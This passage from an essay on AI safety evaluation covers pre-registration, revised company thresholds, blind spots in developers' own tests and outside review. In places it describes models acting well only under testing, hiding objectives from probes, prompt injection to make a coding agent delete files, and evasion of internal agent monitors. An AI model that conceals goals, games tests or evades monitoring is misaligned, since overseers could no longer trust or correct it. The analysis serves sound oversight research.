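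Öztürk also cites *Evaluation Cards* as evidence that almost nobody pre-registers AI tests. The paper reports that the field for a pre-registration link was filled in for 0.0% of the 635 benchmarks, but this shows only that the database contains no links to registrations, not that there are no registrations. The database leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems, which its developers hope to link to later, so an evaluator could have registered a detailed plan on OSF without the field recording it. The field also describes a benchmark, which many evaluators may use, rather than one developer's test of one model.

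STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, would fill many of these gaps for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which safeguards were active during the test, and how many times the evaluators ran it. It also covers how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements over the interpretation.

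These details can change what a result means. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI replaced multiple-choice questions in a public biology benchmark with open-ended ones. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders need a description of them to interpret the score. If a detail could help an attacker, they recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report.

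STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a perfectly reported test could still be too easy. STREAM's question about pre-registration is also weak, because an honest "no" appears to satisfy it. That answer would still help readers, who would then know that the developer might have chosen the pass mark after running the test.

### What governments ask for

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, introduced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Öztürk's Manifund page, it compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. In November, NIST opened a second draft for comment until 22 February 2027, as announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*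 (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.

The best-practice document by NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards. An evaluator could follow it fully and still have no rule for deciding whether a result is good enough.

The UK's AI Security Institute plans its tests in advance, a practice its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls "preregistration". Staff design and approve the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model. The plan covers the risk being studied, the tasks, the scoring, the comparison groups and the kinds of headline statements to expect. It leaves out the final prompts and settings because testers need to adjust those once they have access to the model.

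This omission would be a serious gap in a developer's safety plan, since the developer could pick the prompts that produced the fewest failures. It matters less for the institute, which adjusts its prompts on one set of tasks to draw out a model's strongest capabilities and runs the final test on another. The plans are mainly for quality control when time is short. The institute doesn't mention publishing them, so outsiders may be unable to compare them with its reports. At the time, it also hadn't decided which results would count as crossing each danger threshold, though it aimed to do so in advance.

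Laws now require developers to report some of their safety testing, but not to register test plans. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods and to document adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, a developer defines measurable levels of risk and sends a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before release. It has to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the Office may be able to check claims that the public can't.

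California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it allows developers to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. It does not require them to publish prompts, scoring rules or a dated test plan. A developer could therefore meet these duties with a summary that has all three main problems Chaudhury found.

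*Position* (2026) compares the demands of 21 governance instruments with the evidence available to verify them. It argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify some of the claims that governments now want, particularly that a dangerous property is absent, because a model might behave well in every test and still have a hidden objective. The paper includes results that would count against its argument, such as evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internal workings. Its comparison is less certain for 17 of the instruments, for which the researchers relied on secondary sources. They checked the other four, including Article 55 and SB 53, against the original legal texts.

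### Company thresholds as advance commitments

Several AI companies have published policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. These policies resemble pre-registration because the company states a threshold and its consequence before it knows how a future model will perform. They are much looser, however, because the threshold may be a verbal description with no fixed test, and the company can change the policy.

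The third AI Safety Level (ASL-3) in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires security measures to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this requirement so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by an employee who already had access to "systems that process model weights". Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

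Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change the next day. Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet it. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic considered the change minor and called the excluded employees "sophisticated insiders". Greenblatt doubted this because Anthropic had not explained which systems counted or how many employees could get access to them. The exception might cover anyone who can work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface.

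The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the requirement because it would otherwise have failed. Someone replying to Greenblatt noted that Anthropic keeps an official page listing changes to the policy, which would be odd if it were deliberately gaming its own rules. Another person argued that the revised security level was defensible for the risk of chemical and biological weapons, though too weak for a model that could automate AI research. But even if Anthropic was right about the substance, it revised the requirement when it was about to declare it met, and it probably knew by then which security measures would be ready. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the change was minor without knowing how many employees it excluded.

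A better changelog would have addressed much of this criticism. It would show the old and new wording side by side, with the date of the change, the reason for it and what the company knew at the time. Most usefully, it would record whether the company met the old requirement as well as the new one. If the company met both, the change could not have altered the verdict, and if it met only the new one, readers could judge how much the difference mattered.

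The EU Code partly covers this by requiring an updated framework to include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even if the law had existed in May 2025, it would not have prevented that month's sequence. A company could revise a standard, declare it met eight days later, and still have 22 days to publish its explanation.

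A notice period would prevent a company from weakening a requirement just before a release. If the company committed to publishing any weaker requirement 60 days before it took effect, a model released eight days after publication would have to meet the old requirement, or the company would have to state openly that it was making an exception. Stricter requirements could apply immediately. Changes to the notice period should require the same notice, because otherwise the company could shorten the period and weaken the requirement the next day. Notice does not help if the wording is vague, since a company can reinterpret a phrase like "systems that process model weights" without changing the text.

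Companies still need to be able to revise their thresholds. A threshold written two years before a model exists may rest on a mistaken view of the risk, or depend on a test that turns out to measure something else. New attacks can also make an old requirement too weak. A revision is easiest to defend when the reason for it is unrelated to whether the current model passes. Active Site's researchers, for example, lowered their pass mark before they knew which group it would favour. Companies seldom have that kind of blinding, because the people who revise their policies usually know how the next model is doing.

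One remedy is to revise thresholds on a schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit conclusions be valid for a set period and be reviewed when it ends or when the system changes. A company could likewise review its thresholds on fixed dates that don't fall near a release, and apply any weakened thresholds only to later models.

In the file-deletion example, suppose the agent deletes files in one of the 299 tasks. The developer then decides that a 2% failure rate is acceptable because all its users keep backups. This may be a good reason, and the result would pass under the new threshold. But the developer raised the threshold only after missing the original 1%, so the ledger should list this version as undecided under the registered rule. The 2% threshold should first apply to the next version, in a fresh test.

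## Why tests written by the developer miss failures

Suppose the next version of the coding agent takes its fresh test and deletes nothing in 299 tasks. The developer timestamped the plan, followed it and published the code and records, and outsiders who re-run the test get the same result. But the developer also built the agent, chose the tasks and wrote the grading script. If the developer overlooked a way the agent could lose files, the test does not check for it, and repeating the same test will not reveal it.

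### Failures nobody thought to test

The clean result supports a failure rate below 1% only for tasks drawn the same way as those in the test, which all involved tidying up a project on the developer's list. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, whose results hold only for the conditions tested. For example, a model that spots errors planted in laboratory protocols may be unable to help someone fix a failed experiment.

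Suppose that 90% of users' tasks are tidying and 10% are moving a project to a new server, which the test left out. If the agent deletes files without permission in one in five moves, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If we know nothing about failures during moves, the test rules out only overall rates above 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

The developer can add server moves once someone mentions them, but it is harder to add tasks that nobody has thought of. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, calls this problem "incomplete self-evidence". Builders test the behaviours they had in mind, so there is no evidence that the others work, and a later change can break them without failing any test. Builders rarely find this gap themselves, because they tend to overlook the same things when choosing tests as they did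 while building.

Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a tester fails to draw out an ability, someone with a better method might still succeed.

### When the grader shares the mistake

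A developer can also test the right tasks but misjudge the results. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that if a builder misunderstands what a program should do, the program and its tests can be consistent with each other but both wrong. The developer of the coding agent might think of a deletion as a file disappearing from the project folder. It would then write a permission filter that blocks delete commands and a grading script that lists the files in the folder. Neither would detect the agent emptying a file without removing it, or deleting a backup stored elsewhere.

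Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the company tested its models for social bias on a benchmark that scores answers from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some models scored 0, and the staff were optimistic until one of the benchmark's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They weren't, so the scores were correct but didn't measure how biased the models' answers would be.

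The file-deletion test has the same weakness, because an agent that does nothing deletes nothing. The registered plan should also record how many tasks the agent finished. If it finished only 200 of the 299 and deleted nothing, the upper bound on its deletion rate is 1.49%, which is too high to support the developer's claim.

Using an AI model as the grader can introduce another shared bias. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own output. A developer that grades its model with the same model, or a closely related one, may therefore get a lenient verdict. Using a separate AI agent as the grader helps only if that agent does not pick up the builder's misunderstanding, for example from the builder's code or explanations. Even then, two agents running on the same model may make some of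 the same mistakes.

### Tuning the system to the test

Developers normally fix the failures their tests reveal, which improves the system but makes the same test less informative. Suppose an agent has 20 separate faults, each of which makes it delete files in 0.2% of tasks, for a total failure rate of about 4%. A test of 299 tasks has a 45% chance of revealing any given fault (1 − 0.998²⁹⁹), so on average it reveals nine of the 20. The developer fixes those nine and runs the same 299 tasks again.

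If the agent behaves the same way each time, it now passes with no failures, and the usual formula gives an upper bound on its failure rate of just under 1%. But the other 11 faults are still there, and the true failure rate is about 2.2%. On 299 fresh tasks, this agent would have about a 0.1% chance of passing with no failures. Registering the second run in advance would not help, because the developer would honestly register a test that the agent was already certain to pass.

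Agreement on cases that were available during development is therefore calibration, meaning that the developers adjusted their system to fit those cases. Confirmation needs cases they could not have used. For example, Tiltack and colleagues' publication protocol matched 183 expected results in an in-house check, but only after what they call shared integration. They do not count this as independent confirmation, and they leave testing by outside implementers as an open task.

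### A second test set by the same author

Yang (2026) writes in *AgentTrust* that when the same people develop a system and its benchmark, the benchmark tends to reflect the system's strengths, a problem Yang calls "self-refereeing". AgentTrust is open-source software that checks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to allow, warn about or block them. Yang wrote 300 test scenarios and used them to develop the software, but took three steps against self-refereeing.

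The first was to separate out four rules that recognise made-up web addresses in the test scenarios, such as evil.com. Yang leaves these rules out of the software that users get. AgentTrust gives the right verdict in 97.0% of the 300 scenarios with them and 95.0% without them, a difference of six scenarios. Yang uses the lower figure as the headline result. This is a good fix for one kind of tuning, but someone who knew the scenarios still wrote the remaining rules.

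Yang then froze the rules and wrote a second set of 630 scenarios, deliberately covering tools that the first set had left out. When a new scenario revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule but kept the scenario in the test. The reported 96.7% accuracy therefore includes scenarios that Yang had already used to improve the software. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the figure as a test on unseen cases. The frozen rules' first score on this set would be better evidence of how AgentTrust handles new commands.

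Even that first run would have been independent only in a narrow sense. Yang could not have tuned the frozen rules to scenarios that did not exist yet, but the same person decided what counted as dangerous in both sets. Every scenario in both sets is also a single action, so neither set can test how the rules handle a harmful series of steps that each look harmless, a gap Yang acknowledges. Tiltack and colleagues apply a similar standard to another protocol, noting that its three case studies share an author and so are not independent replications.

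Yang's third step was to publish the scenarios, labels and test scripts, and to invite others to write their own scenarios and dispute the labels. This could solve more of the problem than a second set by the same author, but only if people accept. Yang labelled the original 300 scenarios alone, using a written guide, and describes how outsiders could label a sample for comparison. No one has yet done this comparison, so the labels remain one person's judgment. Yang expects agreement on the verdicts to exceed 0.7, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

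### Many cases from a few ideas

A large test set may contain only a few different ideas. The file-deletion plan takes one task from each of 299 projects, so no two tasks share a project. But if the developer's staff thought of ten ways that tidying could go wrong and wrote about 30 tasks for each, tasks based on the same idea would tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula used earlier for shared projects reduces the 299 tasks to about 31 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result then rises from 1% to about 9%.

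Yang deliberately wrote many scenarios to resemble a harmless counterpart, so that software could not pass by looking for keywords. For example, AgentTrust should allow a command that deletes a folder of downloaded packages but block a nearly identical one that deletes everything on the computer. Such pairs make a test harder to pass by accident, but the two scenarios in a pair are not independent. If all 300 scenarios came in pairs, and results within each pair had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 200 independent scenarios.

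AI models make it easy to write many more test cases. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could generate evaluations in minutes, whereas people took days or months. It also warned that these evaluations could contain the models' social biases and invented facts. If a developer asks its own model for 10,000 tasks, the tasks may be variations on situations that the model already handles well. A developer should therefore report how it produced its cases as well as how many there are.

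### Do builders and testers fail in the same places?

Software engineers have long studied whether people working separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on 1% of inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 0.03% of inputs.

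In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 versions. As Ghanem recounts, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that extra versions could still make a system more reliable in practice despite correlated failures. Internal tests can likewise catch many failures, but fewer than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

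Ghanem applies this idea to AI models that build, defend and test software. Independence, in this account, is a property of a pair, so the same tester may be independent of one builder and share blind spots with another. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the tester misses such a mistake there. If nothing else links the two, the share of situations in which a mistake escapes is:

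average of (b × t) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the tester tends to be weak in the same situations as the builder. Here is an invented example:

| | Ordinary situations | Unusual situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all situations | 90% | 10% | |
| Chance of a mistake | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Chance that the tester misses it | 5% | 55% | 10% |
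| Chance that a mistake escapes | 0.05% | 6.05% | 0.65% |

Mistakes escape in 0.65% of situations, which is 3.25 times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying the two averages, 2% and 10%. Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the builder and tester fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail in the same situations. The ratio can be below 1 if the tester is especially good where the builder is weak.

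Another way to calculate the ratio is to divide the tester's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes that someone else planted. In the example, the tester misses 32.5% of the builder's mistakes but only 10% of planted ones. Positive controls can therefore make a test look better than it is. If the developer's staff alter an agent to delete files in ways they can imagine, their test will probably catch most of those deletions, and they will overestimate how many of the real agent's failures it would catch. They could detect this by calculating the ratio, but they would need examples of the agent's real failures, including ones the test missed, and someone else would usually have to find those.

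AI builders, defenders and testers from a common source may all fail together. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it directly across all three roles, but there is evidence for pairs of roles. Two preprints from 2026 repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents and found many shared failures. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable.

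Switching to another company's model may not remove the shared errors, because companies train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem argues that ordinary programs and mathematical proofs can be more independent of an AI builder, at least for the kinds of faults they cover. A script that compares files before and after a task shares no training data with the agent. But it can reflect its author's narrow idea of what counts as a deletion, and Ghanem notes that mistakes in a specification can pass every check based on that specification.

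### What 300 attempts can do

The 1% bound in the file-deletion test applies to a single task. Someone who wants the agent to delete another person's files, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read, can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, then by the reasoning behind the 299-task bound, n independent attempts all fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

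1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

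The attacker needs about as many attempts as the test has tasks because both numbers come from the equation 0.99ⁿ = 0.05. To keep an attacker with 300 attempts below a 5% chance of success, the developer would need to hold the attacker's success rate per attempt to no more than 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,850. To support that figure, the developer would have to run about 17,500 independent tasks without a failure.

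The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that nobody stops the attacker. It also needs a value of p measured under attack. The registered test used ordinary tidying requests, so a clean result gives no estimate of how often a malicious instruction would work.

Some departures from these assumptions help the defender. If one project in 100 is completely vulnerable and the rest are completely secure, 300 attempts on one randomly chosen project have a 1% chance of success. An attacker who can try 300 different projects again has a 95% chance. The developer could also block an account after ten attempts, which would cut the chance of success to 9.6% unless the attacker opened 30 accounts. But a skilled attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

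The same formula applies without an attacker. If a user gives the agent 300 independent tidying tasks in a year, and each carries a 1% risk of an unauthorised deletion, there is a 95% chance of at least one unauthorised deletion that year.

### What developers can do better than outsiders

Developers still have good reasons to test their own systems. They can work with versions that outsiders never see and fix problems as soon as they find them. They also know how to get the best performance from their models, which an outside test can fail to do. In its 2023 account, Anthropic complained that HELM, Stanford's testing project, gave a misleading picture of Claude because it did not use the conversation format the model was trained on. HELM could also take months to test a new model.

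Anthropic had a similar experience with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that audited its models for dangerous capabilities. After seeing the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is plausible because drawing out a model's full abilities takes skill, and most people with that skill worked at AI companies.

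Internal testers can also use material that is too sensitive to publish. But Anthropic has started giving METR access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). So a developer can share its access and some of its knowledge with outsiders, which weakens the case for relying on internal tests alone.

Internal testers may also become better than many outsiders at finding certain failures. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, related to chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system's results with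 those of bounties that ran from April to September.

Using outsiders' discoveries as the standard is a good idea, but Anthropic's criterion was only that its own findings be "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic set no numerical threshold and judged the result itself. Comparing totals can also hide failures that all the internal tests miss. If the internal system found 100 jailbreaks and outsiders found 40, the internal system would look better, yet it might have missed 30 of the outsiders' 40. Counting how many of the outsiders' jailbreaks the internal system also found would be more informative than comparing totals.

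Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on tests someone built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. This addresses the tendency to treat a score as a direct measure of safety. The paper also includes accidental harm in its definition of a safety evaluation, which helps cover failures that test writers might not think of. For example, a user may ask about a drug dose with no bad intentions and be harmed by a wrong answer. Accidental file deletion is a similar risk.

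The guidance reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. That question suits the file-deletion test, but on its own it does not cover an attacker who can try 300 inputs. Better design alone also does not make a test independent, because the developer may still write all the cases and decide what "the right thing" is.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. In the file-deletion test, for example, the developer assumes that the listed projects resemble users' projects, that the script detects every kind of lost file, and that nobody is trying to make the agent delete anything. If the developer stated these assumptions, outsiders could at least challenge them, starting with the one that looks weakest.

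## What outside adversarial testing adds

A developer can record its assumption that nobody is trying to make the agent delete files, but nobody will know what happens when that assumption is false until someone tries. The developer's own staff can do this, but they tend to miss the same things they missed while building the agent. Outsiders who adapted their attacks to how the safeguards responded have often defeated safeguards that passed their designers' own tests.

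### Review, re-running and attack

"Independent evaluation" can mean three different activities, and a safety claim that relies on one should name it.

| | Outside review | Outside re-running | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do | Read the developer's report and the records behind it | Repeat the test or recompute its results | Try to make the system fail |
| Who chooses the cases | The developer | The developer | The outsiders |
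| What they can find | A conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | A wrong or lucky number | A failure the developer did not test for |
| File-deletion example | They notice that all 299 tasks involve tidying | They run the 299 tasks again and regrade them | They try anything that might make the agent delete someone's files |
| Main weakness | The records may omit the failure | A badly chosen test gives the same result again | A clean result may reflect too little skill, time or access |

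### What makes a test external and adversarial

A test is adversarial if the testers choose their own attacks and change them in response to what the system does. An outside firm that runs the developer's list of prompts is only repeating the developer's test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than simply validate the company's choices.

A test is external if the testers don't depend on the developer. Under Anthropic's criteria, its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for a long investigation at Anthropic in 2026 but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for waiting periods when people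 move between auditors and AI companies, and for standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

Testers also need enough access to the model, because deeper access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

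In a black-box test of safeguards, testers have the same access as most attackers but often far less time, days instead of months. Extra access can partly make up for the lack of time, for example by letting testers switch off one safeguard to examine the next.

Finally, testers need the right to publish. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review of its August report based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted either review. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones it finds acceptable, which is the same problem as a developer publishing only the tests it passed.

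### Three cases in which outsiders found something

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

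METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey. The lowest answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was zero. The survey also told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them for clarification, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it had counted one missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026).

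METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not adequately establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research during months of public use. The review made the survey less convincing as evidence, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. But the review did not change the conclusion about risk, and it came too late to affect the model's release. If Anthropic had registered the survey, readers could have seen whether it had planned to question only the employees whose answers implied more risk.

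The second case concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which could bring dangerous capabilities faster than safety work can keep up. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the gain at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less confident in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

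METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought that calling the speed-up roughly double would have been more informative than calling it less than double. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

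A factor of 1.97 is below two, so Anthropic's sentence was consistent with that indicator, but it stated a verdict without the uncertainty. Under the decision rule for the file-deletion test, if the range includes the threshold, the result is "undecided" and the developer may not claim to be below the threshold.

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for a different quantity at a later date, so it does not by itself show that the August statement was wrong. It is also uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models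 gave 1.4. A registered plan would specify in advance which analysis to use.

The first two cases were reviews, with some recomputation. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. The third case was an attack, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to get past some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind at a leading AI company. An attack can give firmer results than a review because finding a vulnerability refutes the claim that the monitoring has no such gap, however many tests the monitoring had passed before.

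### Short visits, redactions and conflicts of interest

Outside testers often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the summer of 2026, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to analyse that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

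The length of a test matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose a weakness takes one tester six weeks to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour of work. The chance of finding it within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/6), which is 15% after one week, 39% after three and 84% after eleven. A clean result after one week would therefore be little evidence that no such weakness exists.

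Testers also need the company's consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR is not independent enough, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants, who may have to withdraw from an audit because of a personal relationship.

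In both reviews, METR publicly disagreed with part of what Anthropic had reported, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it tells the company what it wants to hear. METR's estimate of the acceleration also went against its own expectations, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, and outsiders can't fully check that judgment. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can criticise a decision but can't stop it, and a company that dislikes the criticism can decline the next investigation.

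Redaction weakens the check further. For its November assessment, METR had about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

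Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could increase the risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR wrote that readers have to do this "much more than would be ideal". Redactions on this scale are avoidable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out.

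Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

### Models that recognise tests

A tester's independence does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. AI models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and a model that behaves better in tests will look safer than it is. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests in its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a machine-written summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Outside attackers may make the problem worse, because their requests are often stranger than those of ordinary users. Studying records of real use would partly help, but outsiders can do this only if the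 company lets them see its logs.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base a more general argument on this problem in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, the position paper that compared 21 governance instruments with the evidence available to verify them. A model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one whenever it might be under test produce the same record of good behaviour, so nobody can tell from the record which is which. Better attacks don't help as long as the second model keeps concealing its objective. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective.

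They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability and can support limited claims about bias or robustness. To check for hidden objectives, they also want outsiders to examine the model's internal workings. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones.

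That is a good result, but if deception were rare, most of the probe's flags would be false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, and a probe caught 95% of the deceptive answers, only about 9% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu also cite a blind contest in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did better than a team without access to the data, but this comparison can't show how much the tools contributed. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

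The best reply to their argument is that it requires perfect concealment. A model that conceals its objective imperfectly will sometimes slip, and a long run of clean tests then counts as evidence. Suppose that a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in 1% of tests, independently. After 300 clean tests, the probability falls to:

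0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.99³⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

This is a large reduction, but far from proof. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If the tester thinks that half of all models with hidden objectives would conceal them perfectly, 300 clean tests reduce the probability only to about 5.5%, and no number of further tests could bring it below about 5.3%. The tester can't estimate that share from the tests, because a model that conceals its objective perfectly would pass all of them.

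Researchers can estimate how often concealment fails by training models to have hidden objectives and asking outsiders to find them. These positive controls have the weakness described earlier, because an objective that arises by accident may be harder to find than one that researchers planted. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden objective, but Seth and Sankarapu are right that they cannot rule one out.

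### Auditors inside the company

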